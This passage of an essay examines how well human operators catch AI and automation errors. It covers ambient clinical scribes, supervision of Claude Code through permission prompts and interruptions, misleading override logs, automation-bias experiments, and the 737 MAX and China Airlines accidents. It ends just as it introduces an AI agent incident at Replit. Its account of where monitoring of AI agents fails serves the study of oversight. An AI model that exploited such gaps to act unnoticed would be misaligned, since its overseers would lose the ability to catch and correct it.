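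Other errors also produce readable sentences. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (2026) lists statements that the scribe attributes to the wrong speaker and statements that it keeps after someone has corrected them. Suppose a patient says they take a tablet twice a day, then checks the medicine box and says it is once. A note with the first answer looks fine, and the clinician will catch the error only if they remember the correction.

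This checking takes time. In a simulation cited in *For the record*, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. In *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden* (2025), some clinicians said editing and proofreading offset part of the time they had saved. Some have responded by using the scribe only for the sections of a note they consider reliable, according to *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (2026). This reduces the number of errors they have to find.

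### Supervising coding agents

Programmers can often test AI-written code by running it, which makes many mistakes easier to find than an error in a medical note. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code, its coding agent, which edits files and runs commands. By default, the agent needs the user's permission for every action, but users can turn on automatic approval. They can also interrupt the agent while it works.

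People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of them, while people with around 750 sessions used it in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is the agent's work from the user's instruction until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, in which beginners check each step in advance and experienced users let the agent work until something needs their attention.

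That is plausible, but the numbers do not show that experienced users catch more mistakes. A beginner who refuses a bad command at the permission prompt has no need to interrupt, so some of the increase would appear even if beginners and experts caught the same errors. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical about the same data and stresses that experienced users give the agent more freedom without intervening much more often. Even experienced users let about 91% of turns run without interruption, and nobody knows how many of those turns contained a mistake they should have stopped.

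Many interruptions have little to do with failure. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases and stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Others already had the help they needed or wanted to do the next step themselves. The company's own model, Claude, classified the reasons, and the researchers could not check the classifications because privacy rules prevented them from reading the sessions.

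The agent also stops on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. This reduces how much the user has to watch, if the agent stops at the right moments. When it misunderstands a request and registers no uncertainty, it doesn't ask, and the user has to notice the problem without help.

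People seem to be less involved in the tasks that are hardest to check. Among Anthropic customers who build their own agents on its models, humans had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. The study covers late 2025 and early 2026, when 99.9% of Claude Code turns finished within about 45 minutes. Users whose agents work for longer than that have more to review at once.

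### What the operators knew that the AI did not

Clinicians had the biggest advantage over the AI system they were checking. They took part in the visit, so they were present for everything the scribe heard, and many of the decisions in the note were their own. Programmers have a similar advantage because they know what the program is for, and much of that never appears in the code, but they may not have read what the agent wrote.

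The Duke nurses were in a weaker position to catch errors because they relied mainly on the patient's chart, and the model's data came from the same records. Their clinical experience helped them see when a high score had a harmless explanation, but a wrong blood pressure reading in the chart could distort both the model's score and the nurse's judgment. The physician who could examine the patient had a better chance of noticing the mistake.

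Allegheny's screeners also used the same records as the model, but the fault happened to be in the queries that fed the model. The records were correct, so anyone who opened them could see the true history. If the records had been wrong, the screeners would have had only the information from the call.

Separate information helps only if something leads the operator to use it. Screeners have to handle the call whatever the score is. A clinician has to see the patient before there is a note to check, but will remember the visit less well if they sign the day's notes in the evening. At Duke, by contrast, a nurse opened a chart because the model had flagged the patient, so nothing prompted a check when the model missed someone, as with the dashboard's low-risk marks. Programmers who turn on automatic approval are no longer prompted to review each action and have to decide for themselves when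 to look.

### Why override logs make oversight look better than it is

An override log records an error that nobody notices as an ordinary acceptance, which limits what it can show about how well operators catch errors. An organisation that wants to measure this will probably start with the log, because the software creates one anyway.

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs and 100 of them are wrong. Operators correctly override 40 of the wrong ones and mistakenly override 10 good ones. Oversight would look good to a reviewer who checked only the 50 overrides, because 80% were justified, but the operators missed 60 of the 100 errors. The acceptance rate would also overstate the system's accuracy, since operators accepted 95% of its outputs and only 90% were right.

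If the operators then get tired and override half as often, with 20 justified overrides and 5 mistaken ones, missed errors rise from 60 to 80. The share of justified overrides is still 80%, however, and the acceptance rate rises to 97.5%. A manager who sees only the log could conclude that the operators are as careful as ever and that the AI has improved.

Real intervention figures can be just as ambiguous. Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per Claude Code session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December. The number would fall if the agent worked better, but also if its users were less attentive. Anthropic also found that the success rate on the hardest tasks had doubled, which supports the first explanation, but Claude again judged whether the tasks succeeded. The 86% cancellation rate for Duke's earlier sepsis alerts looks like frequent human correction, but people may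 have closed many of those pop-ups out of habit.

Logs also omit some good work. A screener who gives a doubtful score less weight than usual leaves no record of the correction, and neither does a Duke nurse who reviews a patient's chart and builds a convincing case from a bare alert. A log can therefore undercount the errors that people fix while also hiding the ones they miss. These two gaps may differ greatly in size, so they can't be assumed to cancel out.

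The Allegheny study largely avoided the problem because the researchers recalculated scores for every call they analysed, including calls in which the screener had gone along with a wrong score. Laboratory experiments do something similar by planting a known number of errors. But the Allegheny study's check against social workers' decisions covered only families who received a visit, so it missed any child in danger whose call a screener had turned down.

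Most organisations cannot recalculate the right answer for every case, but they can check a random sample of the outputs that operators accepted. A clinic that uses an AI scribe could ask a second clinician to compare some signed notes, including ones that nobody had edited, with recordings of the visits. The clinic would need patients' consent to keep the recordings, and the checks would take up some of the clinician time that the scribe was supposed to save.

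## How often do people notice that an AI system is wrong?

Experiments can measure missed errors more directly than override logs, because the researchers know which AI outputs are wrong. In most experiments, people often follow wrong advice, and many judge cases less accurately with it than they would have alone. The size of the effect depends heavily on the task, the participants and what the researchers measure.

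### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation, or to do nothing when the system gives no alert, despite evidence against it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes an early demonstration with pilots in a simulator. An automated checklist wrongly told the pilots to shut down an engine that was not on fire, and 75% did so even though other cockpit indicators contradicted the checklist. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake.

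Shutting down the healthy engine was an error of commission, in which someone acts on a wrong cue. An error of omission is a failure to act because the system gave no prompt, as when the hypothetical night-shift nurse moved on from a patient after seeing a low-risk mark.

Either error counts as automation bias only if the person could have found the contrary evidence. Jovchevski and colleagues exclude cases in which workload or poor design makes that evidence impractical to find. By this test, the night nurse may not have been biased. The heart-rate chart was available, but on an understaffed ward with alarms going off all night, the nurse may not have had time to read it. A hospital that calls such a mistake bias will probably try to correct the nurse when it should be looking at staffing.

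Jovchevski and colleagues call automation bias weak when people never look at the evidence against the machine's output, and strong when they look at it and follow the machine anyway. An experiment by Rosbach and colleagues with 28 pathology experts found strong bias. The experts estimated what share of the cells in an image were tumour cells, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, they replaced their own assessment with the AI's. This improved the estimate 29 times and made a correct estimate wrong 38 times.

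Those 38 cases are about 7% of all 560 assisted estimates, including those for which the AI's advice was good, so 7% is not the share of wrong advice that the experts followed. Time pressure did not make the experts give up correct estimates more often, but it made the resulting errors larger.

The 29 improved estimates show that deferring to a machine can be sensible, especially for someone unsure of their own answer. It becomes a bias when people trust the system more than its record justifies. Klingbeil and colleagues ran a trust game in which players saw another player's past choices and decided whether to cooperate. Among those who thought the other player very likely to refuse, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% did so when given advice to cooperate that was labelled as an AI's. Advice labelled as an expert's had no significant effect.

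Complacency is a lapse in monitoring. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. They then detect fewer malfunctions than they would if they did the whole job by hand. Automation bias occurs even when people have a single task, such as interpreting a heart tracing with a computer's reading beside it.

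Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, say that wrong advice from a decision aid triggers automation bias, while missing advice exposes complacency. On the ward, a nurse who accepted a false low-risk mark would be showing automation bias. If the dashboard stopped rating one patient and nobody noticed for an hour, that would be complacency. The two overlap, since a nurse who never checks a low-risk mark has also stopped monitoring, and Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that attention plays a central part in both.

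### Why rare failures are harder to spot

According to *The message matters*, a paper on computer aids for breast screening, many laboratory studies have found that people miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rarer. Research with expert mammographers found the same effect in a clinic. Initial screening misses an estimated 20–40% of cancers, partly because cancers are rare.

An operator who checks a good AI system is also looking for something rare. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* reviewed seven studies of AI on real screening mammograms, covering 447,676 examinations. In the pooled results, false negatives, in which the AI passed a mammogram from a woman with cancer, made up 0.02% of examinations at the setting that flagged the most mammograms and 0.12% at the setting that flagged the fewest. False alarms were far more common, at 72%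 and 11% respectively. A radiologist working with such a system therefore gets constant practice at dismissing false alarms but almost none at noticing cancers the AI has missed.

The studies of rarity concern tumours and other visual targets, so applying them to AI errors is an inference. Research on how much people rely on AI gives this inference some support. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* (Tajima, 2026) draws on experiments by Yin and colleagues in which online workers predicted whether speed daters would want to meet again. Workers told that the AI model was 60% accurate agreed with about 75% of its predictions, while those told it was 95% accurate agreed with about 82%. The model's actual accuracy on the cases both groups saw was 80%.

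Tajima models the rate of uncaught errors as the rate at which people follow the AI multiplied by the rate at which it is wrong. Suppose a system is 60% accurate and people follow it 75% of the time, whether or not it is right. They catch a quarter of its errors, and 30 of every 100 outputs are errors that get through. If the system is instead 95% accurate and people follow it 82% of the time, they catch only 18% of its errors, but only about four of every 100 outputs are errors that get through. The more accurate system is safer overall, even though its operators catch a smaller share of its errors.

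This model is crude, because people do reject wrong advice more often than right advice. It also counts every error as equally bad, although Bainbridge warned that operators who are out of practice may handle a rare failure poorly. In *The higher the tree, the harder it falls*, a talk for NASA, Wickens (2021) compared automation to a tree that a lumberjack fells, in that the more automation helps while it works, the more harm it does when it fails.

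### Nurses and a misleading prediction

Morey and colleagues, who came up with the night nurse example, also tested how people with nursing training use a similar tool. They recruited 450 nursing students at Ohio State University and 12 licensed nurses. Most of the students were undergraduates, with varying amounts of clinical training. Each participant reviewed ten historical intensive care cases as if monitoring the patients remotely, and rated their concern about each from 0 to 10. Participants performed well if they gave high ratings to patients who were heading for an emergency and low ratings to the others.

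Every case came with a display of the patient's details, vital signs and laboratory results, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). The researchers compared four conditions:

- no AI help
- a percentage showing how likely the AI thought it was that the patient would need emergency care
- AI annotations that highlighted relevant data on the display
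- both the percentage and the annotations

Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

A loss can exceed 100% because the percentages are relative to how well participants told emergency patients from the others without AI. Suppose that, without AI, they gave emergencies an average concern rating of 7 and the other patients 4, a gap of 3 points. An improvement of 53% to 67% would widen the gap to between 4.6 and 5 points. A loss of 96% would shrink it to about a tenth of a point, so the ratings would hardly distinguish the two groups. A loss of 120% would reverse the gap, and participants would rate the stable patients as slightly more concerning than the emergencies.

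These figures show that participants lost their ability to sort patients when given the worst predictions. They cover only the best and worst predictions, and most predictions lie somewhere between. They also don't show what share of participants noticed an error, since a concern rating can move a little or a lot. The cases involved were not especially hard, and participants without AI easily handled some that the algorithm did poorly on. A human check should be most useful on those cases, but when participants were given misleading predictions on them, they consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa.

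Adding the annotations to a prediction made no significant difference, even when the highlighted data did not support the prediction. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and Michael Rayo, one of the researchers, told Ohio State University that the bar "swept everything else away". The bar is also much easier to use because it gives an answer, whereas nurses have to interpret the highlighted data before they can use them to question that answer. Annotations on their own had the same kind of effect as predictions, only weaker, so they could also mislead.

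Further analysis by Morey and colleagues suggested that participants could not reliably tell right predictions from wrong ones. They think this was because the AI changed how participants thought about the patient, not because participants were lazy or had decided to let the AI do the work. That may be so, but ratings are indirect evidence of thinking. A participant who formed an opinion as usual and then moved it towards the bar could have given similar ratings.

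The experiment used Joint Activity Testing, a method Rayo's laboratory developed in 2020. In a test, people work with an AI tool on increasingly difficult cases, chosen so that the tool does well on some, moderately on others and badly on the rest. The researchers then report the results separately for each level of AI performance.

An average would hide the few cases in which an AI tool makes nurses perform much worse. If nurses did 60% better on 95 patients and 110% worse on the other five, their average improvement would still be more than 50%, and a hospital might buy the tool without learning about the five. Testing the algorithm alone would reveal even less. Morey and colleagues say that every technology they tested with people had looked impressive in isolation, and that every test exposed significant weaknesses.

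The method is slower and more expensive than automated tests of an algorithm, and designing the cases takes expertise. It measures how badly people do when a prediction is misleading, but a hospital also needs to know how often its patients will get such a prediction, and must find that out elsewhere.

### Measuring how much performance survives

Joint Activity Testing compares separate cases, so it does not track how people adjust when a system they have been using becomes unreliable. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) proposes a measure of this adjustment and applies it to existing data from five public studies with 1,074 participants in total.

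The measure, functional resilience or FR, starts from a person's performance before the AI's quality changes. Liu divides performance in each later period by that baseline. A ratio of 0.8, for example, means a shortfall of 0.2, and a period in which the person does better than before counts as a shortfall of zero. Then:

FR = 1 − the average shortfall

A score of 1 means performance never fell below the baseline, and a score of 0 means it was lost entirely. Because the score is averaged over time, a long slump lowers it more than a brief dip to the same low point.

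The main example is a chess experiment with 30 trials, in which players chose a move, saw an AI suggestion and then made a final choice. For one group, the AI's quality fell from 80% to 20% after the twentieth trial. The share of good final moves was .696 in the ten trials before the change, .208 in the next five and .328 in the last five. The last two figures are .299 and .471 of the earlier share, and the average of these ratios gives an FR of .385.

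The players' first choices, made before they saw any suggestion, hardly changed over the same period, so the drop in scores came from the suggestions. A player who copied every suggestion would have scored roughly .80 before the change and .20 after it. The actual scores were .696 and .208, which suggests that players copied many of the suggestions. The later rise to .328 shows that some players were adjusting, but of the 48 in this group whose baseline was high enough to analyse individually, only four had got back to 90% of it by the end.

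Given enough time, people should find it fairly easy to notice that an AI is wrong four times out of five, but ten trials may not have been enough. FR also depends on the baseline. It rose to .443 when Liu used all of the first twenty trials as the baseline instead of only trials 11 to 20.

A more basic problem is that the baseline includes help from a good AI. A player who spotted every bad suggestion and went back to playing unaided could still have scored below .696 because the useful suggestions were gone. FR therefore combines the loss of good help with the harm from bad advice.

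Liu's second measure avoids this by comparing each person's initial answer with their final answer on the cases where the AI was wrong. It can only be used in studies where people commit to an answer before they see the advice. Two of the datasets, one on judgements about art and one on skin conditions, each had 24 cases, five of them with wrong advice.

| | Art | Dermatology |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 244 non-experts | 223 people, with 15.5 years of dermatology experience on average |
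| Correct before wrong advice | .512 | .510 |
| Correct after wrong advice | .340 | .439 |
| Kept a correct answer when the advice was wrong | .666 | .851 |
| Corrected a wrong answer when the advice was right | .306 | .100 |

Bad advice lowered accuracy by about seven percentage points in the dermatology group and about seventeen in the art group. Liu warns against reading much into the difference, because both the people and the tasks differed. Accuracy before advice matters as much as the drop, because operators are a weak check on errors they would have made themselves. On the cases where the AI was wrong, even the dermatology group got only about half right before any advice. In the other half, their initial answers were already wrong, so the AI's error could go uncaught even if the advice swayed no one.

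Someone who ignores an AI system's advice won't be misled by its errors, but hasn't noticed them either. To tell noticing from ignoring, a study has to include both right and wrong advice and report what people did with each. The dermatology group resisted wrong advice well, but they also made little use of right advice, correcting only a tenth of their own mistakes when the AI offered the correct answer. In the art study, people who did better on the cases with wrong advice tended to do worse on the 19 cases with right advice (a correlation of −.419).

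The trip-planning data show why the first answer is needed. Accuracy after wrong advice ranged from .209 to .721 across six versions of the task, and the more complex versions seemed to leave people much more exposed to bad advice. But people had done almost as badly on the complex versions before they saw any advice. Across all 258 participants, the wrong advice lowered accuracy only from .473 to .457. A reviewer who looked only at final answers would have blamed the AI for mistakes that people were already making. (The fifth dataset, on logical reasoning, tests whether a tutorial helps.)

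Liu examined these datasets while developing the measures, so the datasets illustrate the measures more than they confirm them. Each person in the art and dermatology studies received only five wrong recommendations, so an individual's score would be very rough. A hospital could not use a test that short to decide which staff are good at catching errors.

### Wounds and written cases

Wrong advice also had a strong effect on qualified clinicians. In *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making*, Kücking, Busch and colleagues (2026) asked 223 physicians and nurses to judge from photographs whether wounds showed maceration, skin damage from too much moisture. The clinicians worked first alone and then with AI recommendations, some correct and some incorrect.

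The odds of a correct decision were ten times as high with a correct recommendation as with an incorrect one. Odds are not the same as probability. If a clinician given wrong advice had a one in three chance of being right (odds of 1 to 2), a clinician given correct advice would have odds of 5 to 1, or a chance of about 83%.

Skill and experience also mattered, but less. Strong performance without AI multiplied the odds of a correct decision by 2.44, and longer work experience multiplied them by 1.89. Clinicians' trust in AI made no significant difference, so a manager could not have identified the careful checkers by asking how much they trusted it. The AI had no clear effect on overall accuracy, which combined a gain when its recommendations were right with a loss when they were wrong.

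The clinicians may have had little reason to be suspicious, and people who expect a tool to work will read its output differently from people who have seen it fail. *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support* (Kücking et al.) describes an experiment with the same pattern of six images alone and six with AI. Half of the recommendations were wrong, and the researchers did not tell participants that any could be.

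*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half of the doctors received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

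Doctors offered unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed advice scored 73.3%. For the leading diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%. These are averages over six cases, and the flawed advice contained planted errors in only three. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the doctors offered flawed advice named the right diagnosis in about 62% of the cases with errors. So they often avoided the error, though not necessarily by spotting it. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, and some may have avoided the errors because they never opened the advice.

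Both groups had access to AI, so part of the difference may again come from losing correct AI help. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that included a group given no explanation. Among 111 medical students, misleading AI explanations significantly reduced diagnostic accuracy, and correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. This suggests that, at least for these novices, the misleading explanations themselves did harm.

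### Short tasks and experienced staff

It is unclear how closely any of these experiments resemble real work. A nurse on a ward can look at the patient, ask a colleague and come back in twenty minutes. Most of the experiments allow only one judgement per case, made from a screen, so they measure whether people catch an error at first sight and provide little evidence about whether they would have contained it later. *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence* acknowledges that its experiment deliberately left out time pressure and other conditions of clinical work. Staff who use a tool for months may also learn where it tends to go wrong. The screeners in Allegheny County, who resisted many of the faulty risk scores, were doing their normal job with records they knew how to read.

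The researchers also decide how much trust a participant starts with. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. Dratsch's team made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. According to the review, the comparison is sound, but the figures should not be applied to practice, partly because the study used no real AI product.

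An error rate of 12 in 40 is also hundreds of times the rate at which the screening systems missed cancers. The laboratory setting could distort the result in either direction. Frequent errors give people a chance to become suspicious, so participants could seem more alert than they would be on an ordinary day. But without a patient, a colleague or any history with the tool, they also have less information to check a wrong answer against. A session lasting an afternoon cannot show the complacency or expertise that might develop over a year.

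The experimenters answer that experience protects people less than the critics assume. Parasuraman and Manzey found both complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, which also affected teams. In one study that Jovchevski and colleagues cite, experienced pilots made more errors of omission than inexperienced ones. Morey and colleagues say that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from an AI mistake. Rayo adds that companies are building these tools for nursing students, among others, and that the students took part as a course activity. Rayo also considers 462 participants a large number for such a study. Most of the laboratory's earlier tests, on real technologies, had 20 to 30.

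The results on experience are more mixed than that reply suggests. Experience helped in the mammogram and wound studies, but even the very experienced radiologists followed much of the wrong advice. Their mistakes show that expertise alone is not enough. But these experts were also working on short, artificial tasks, so the studies don't show how they would do with their own patients and with colleagues around them.

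Planting errors is the only practical way to collect enough failures to study, because real ones are rare. At a rate of one missed cancer in 830 mammograms, a radiologist would have to read more than 4,000 mammograms to encounter five, and someone would have to follow up the patients to learn which five they were. A fairer test of experienced staff would hide a few known errors among months of their ordinary cases, at close to the real rate, and let them use whatever help they normally have. It would need many participants, since each would see only a few errors, and a second reader to correct every planted error before it reached a patient.

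## What lets an operator stop a failure in time?

An operator can notice a failure, understand it and know what to do about it, and still be too late. Each of these steps takes time, and together they have to fit into the time before serious harm:

time to notice + time to diagnose + time to act < time to serious harm

The time an operator has to stop a failure starts running when the failure begins, even if nobody can see it yet. Suppose an automated pump begins giving a patient too much of a drug, and the dose will become dangerous after 30 minutes. A nurse takes 20 minutes to notice, 8 to work out that the pump is at fault and 5 to stop it and connect another. That is 33 minutes, which is too late. Practice at swapping pumps might save a minute or two, while a display that shows the dose climbing could save ten. A limit on how quickly the pump can raise the dose might extend the 30 minutes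 to an hour, in which case the nurse would be in time without working any faster.

The condition simplifies real work, because the steps overlap. The nurses with the frozen drug cabinet were searching for drugs long before anyone knew why it had frozen. Acting before diagnosing saves time, but it may only delay the problem. Response times also vary, so if a designer allows only as much time as the typical operator needs, about half of operators will be too slow.

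### Observability and directability

*Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (Dekker and Woods, 2024) describes automation that makes the condition hard to meet because it is strong, silent and difficult to direct. Each property affects a different part of the sum.

Strong automation has the authority to act without asking anyone. This tends to shorten the time to harm, because a wrong output leads directly to a wrong action. Silent automation has low observability, so operators cannot easily see what it is doing, why, or what it will do next, and they take longer to notice and diagnose a failure. Automation with low directability is hard to redirect or stop, so operators also take longer to intervene.

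A system can be hard to observe even when it shows operators a lot of data. In the experiment by Morey and colleagues, highlighting the relevant data did not help nurses resist a misleading prediction. An off switch also gives operators only a little ability to direct a system. Dekker and Woods want operators to be able to redirect automation before they have to take full manual control. Manual control becomes harder, and sometimes impossible, as machines take over more of the work.

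### The Boeing 737 MAX

The main example is a pair of Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and at steep angles they tended to push its nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS to counter this. MCAS operated when the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. If a sensor showed the nose too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

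The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time. The day before the first crash, a mechanic in Indonesia fitted a refurbished sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*. An earlier repair had left the sensor 21 degrees out of alignment, and nobody noticed when it was installed, according to HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*. From then on, MCAS received readings showing a dangerously high nose when the aircraft was flying normally.

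A warning light could have alerted pilots that the two sensors disagreed, but because of a software bug, it worked only on aircraft with a separate optional feature, which Lion Air had not bought (the Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019)). The flight manual and the pilots' training did not mention MCAS. The bad sensor set off other warnings that were easy to notice, but none of them pointed to MCAS. The captain's control column shook, as it does when an aircraft is about to stall, and the cockpit displays showed conflicting airspeeds and altitudes.

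The best account of what the crews did next is *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. After the flaps retracted on Lion Air flight 610, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The pilots countered with the electric trim switches on their control wheels, which also move the stabilizer. Five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS started again.

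The pilots then extended the flaps for almost two minutes. This disabled MCAS, but they had no way of knowing that, and they retracted the flaps again. Over the next six minutes, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The pilots countered every push until the last few, which they only partly reversed, and all 189 people on board died.

This crew noticed the problem and acted on it repeatedly, but they didn't know what was causing it, and each action gained them only a few seconds. Dekker and Woods add that MCAS moved the stabilizer faster than the pilots' switches could move it back.

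A different crew had contained the same fault in the same aircraft on its previous flight. They too had countered several pushes before they realised that the aircraft was trimming itself nose-down. A third pilot riding in the cockpit helped by recognising what was happening. The captain used two cutout switches to disconnect the stabilizer's electric motor. When the captain turned it back on, the problem returned almost at once, so the captain disconnected it again and left it off. The crew trimmed the aircraft with a hand-turned wheel for the rest of the flight. After landing, the captain told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude alerts and a warning light for control feel. The NTSB's summary does not list the repeated trimming among the problems the captain reported.

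By the second crash, in March 2019, regulators had issued a procedure for bad sensor readings that told pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 discussed the switches after the second push and apparently used them. But they had only partly reversed the first push, and with the motor disconnected they had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. The hand wheel should have let them correct this, but according to Dekker and Woods, the aircraft was flying so fast that the air pressed on the tail too hard for them to turn the wheel.

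The cutout switches disconnected both MCAS and the pilots' own electric trim. The crew had to reconnect MCAS to get back the only control strong enough to raise the nose. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief nose-up inputs from the pilots. Five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died. A switch that disabled MCAS but left the pilots their electric trim would have given this crew a much better chance of recovering.

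CBS News reports that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond in about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its own test pilots took more than ten and described the condition as "catastrophic". That is as long as a full MCAS push, and an ordinary crew in flight may well be slower than a test pilot in a simulator. Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certified the aircraft, also let manufacturers assume "immediate action" by the pilot, which in effect allowed almost no time to notice and diagnose the failure.

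Boeing's safety tests did little to correct the assumption. The company moved the stabilizer in a simulator the way MCAS would, but it did not simulate a faulty sensor, so the pilots never had to deal with a shaking column and conflicting displays at the same time. Indonesian investigators found that Boeing had also not considered repeated MCAS activations. The NTSB asked the FAA to make manufacturers account for every alert that comes with a failure, and to require cockpit systems that show pilots what to do first.

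Boeing has maintained that the crews had a way to recover. The earlier Lion Air flight gives this some support, since its crew found one. Dekker and Woods reply that analysts who find a way to recover after an accident have time and knowledge that the pilots lacked. The NTSB compared the three flights and found that the crews responded differently from one another and that none responded as Boeing had assumed. This also counts against using Boeing's view as a basis for design. The safeguard worked on only one of the three flights, which had an extra pilot in the cockpit, so it was too weak to rely on.

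### More automation, worse failures

Experiments suggest that these accidents are part of a wider pattern. Wickens's comparison of automation to a felled tree comes from a debate about how much of a job to automate. In 2014, he and three other researchers tested the analogy in a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it did more within a stage of the work or took on later stages. The stages, in order, are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

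The researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment and calculated how closely performance tracked the degree of automation, on a scale from −1 to 1. More automation went with better performance when the automation worked (.51), but with worse performance when it broke down and people had to do the task by hand (−.34). With more automation, people also tended to know less about what was going on (−.29).

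The trade-off was steepest where automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. In the six experiments that spanned this change, the figures were .68 for routine work and −.90 after a breakdown. The researchers think that people who choose actions themselves stay better informed about the situation. Only nine of the 18 experiments measured performance after a breakdown, so the −.90 must rest on very few studies. The analysis also used rankings, so it cannot measure how much worse people did.

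The result may not apply to skilled operators, mainly because most of the participants were students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed crews in a full nuclear power plant simulator. With more automation, the crews handled failures no worse and were more aware of the situation.

Wickens and colleagues objected that the simulator crews faced a stuck valve in the plant, while the automated procedures they were using kept working. The objection is strong because good automation should help people deal with a broken valve, and that help is little evidence of what happens when the automation itself fails. They also noted that the awareness measure tested whether operators knew which readings mattered, not whether they knew what the readings were. They accept that the question is still open for complex workplaces.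 The meta-analysis gives designers a reason to leave the choice of action to the operator when a breakdown would leave little time to take over, even though everyday performance would be somewhat worse.

### Automation that hands over late

Automation can also use up the time an operator has to respond, because correcting for a fault can hide it. Bainbridge warned of this problem, which nearly destroyed a China Airlines Boeing 747 in 1985.

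NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) describes how Flight 006 lost power in its outer right engine while cruising on autopilot at 41,000 feet, northwest of San Francisco. The left engines were now producing more thrust than the right, so the aircraft tended to swing to the right. Pilots normally correct this with the rudder, but the autopilot could not use it. The autopilot kept the wings close to level using only the control surfaces on the wings, while the aircraft slowed down.

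For several minutes the crew concentrated on the engine and the falling speed. The captain had the flight engineer try to restart the engine at 41,000 feet, although restarts were only possible below 30,000. Then the captain disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster. This also removed the correction that had been holding the wings up, and the aircraft rolled to the right and fell into cloud. The pilots saw their attitude displays rotate and thought the instruments had failed. They regained control at 9,500 feet, after falling about six miles. Two of the 274 people on board had serious injuries.

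The NTSB blamed the captain, who fixated on the engine, failed to monitor the instruments and relied too much on the autopilot. But the autopilot had also made the aircraft look steadier than it was, and the captain had to take over from it at the worst moment. The crew had enough time to respond, but they spent most of it on the engine because the more urgent danger was barely visible.

Rayo and colleagues re-analysed eighteen aviation events and found, in Woods's summary, that automation compensating for other misbehaving automation can put an aircraft into states that are even harder to recover from. Crews who struggle to manage their automated systems can face "bumpy, large, and late transfers of control".

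A well-designed autopilot would keep correcting for uneven thrust while showing the crew how much correction it was applying, and would warn them before it reached its limit so that they could take over in stages. One that disengaged at the first sign of uneven thrust would be little help, because it would hand over problems it could easily have managed. Warnings have to come early enough to be useful but not so often that crews learn to dismiss them, as staff at Duke did with their first sepsis alerts.

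### The Replit incident

An AI agent's failure can cause harm within a few seconds. Shelby writes more generally that an autonomous system's errors spread too quickly for a person to intervene.

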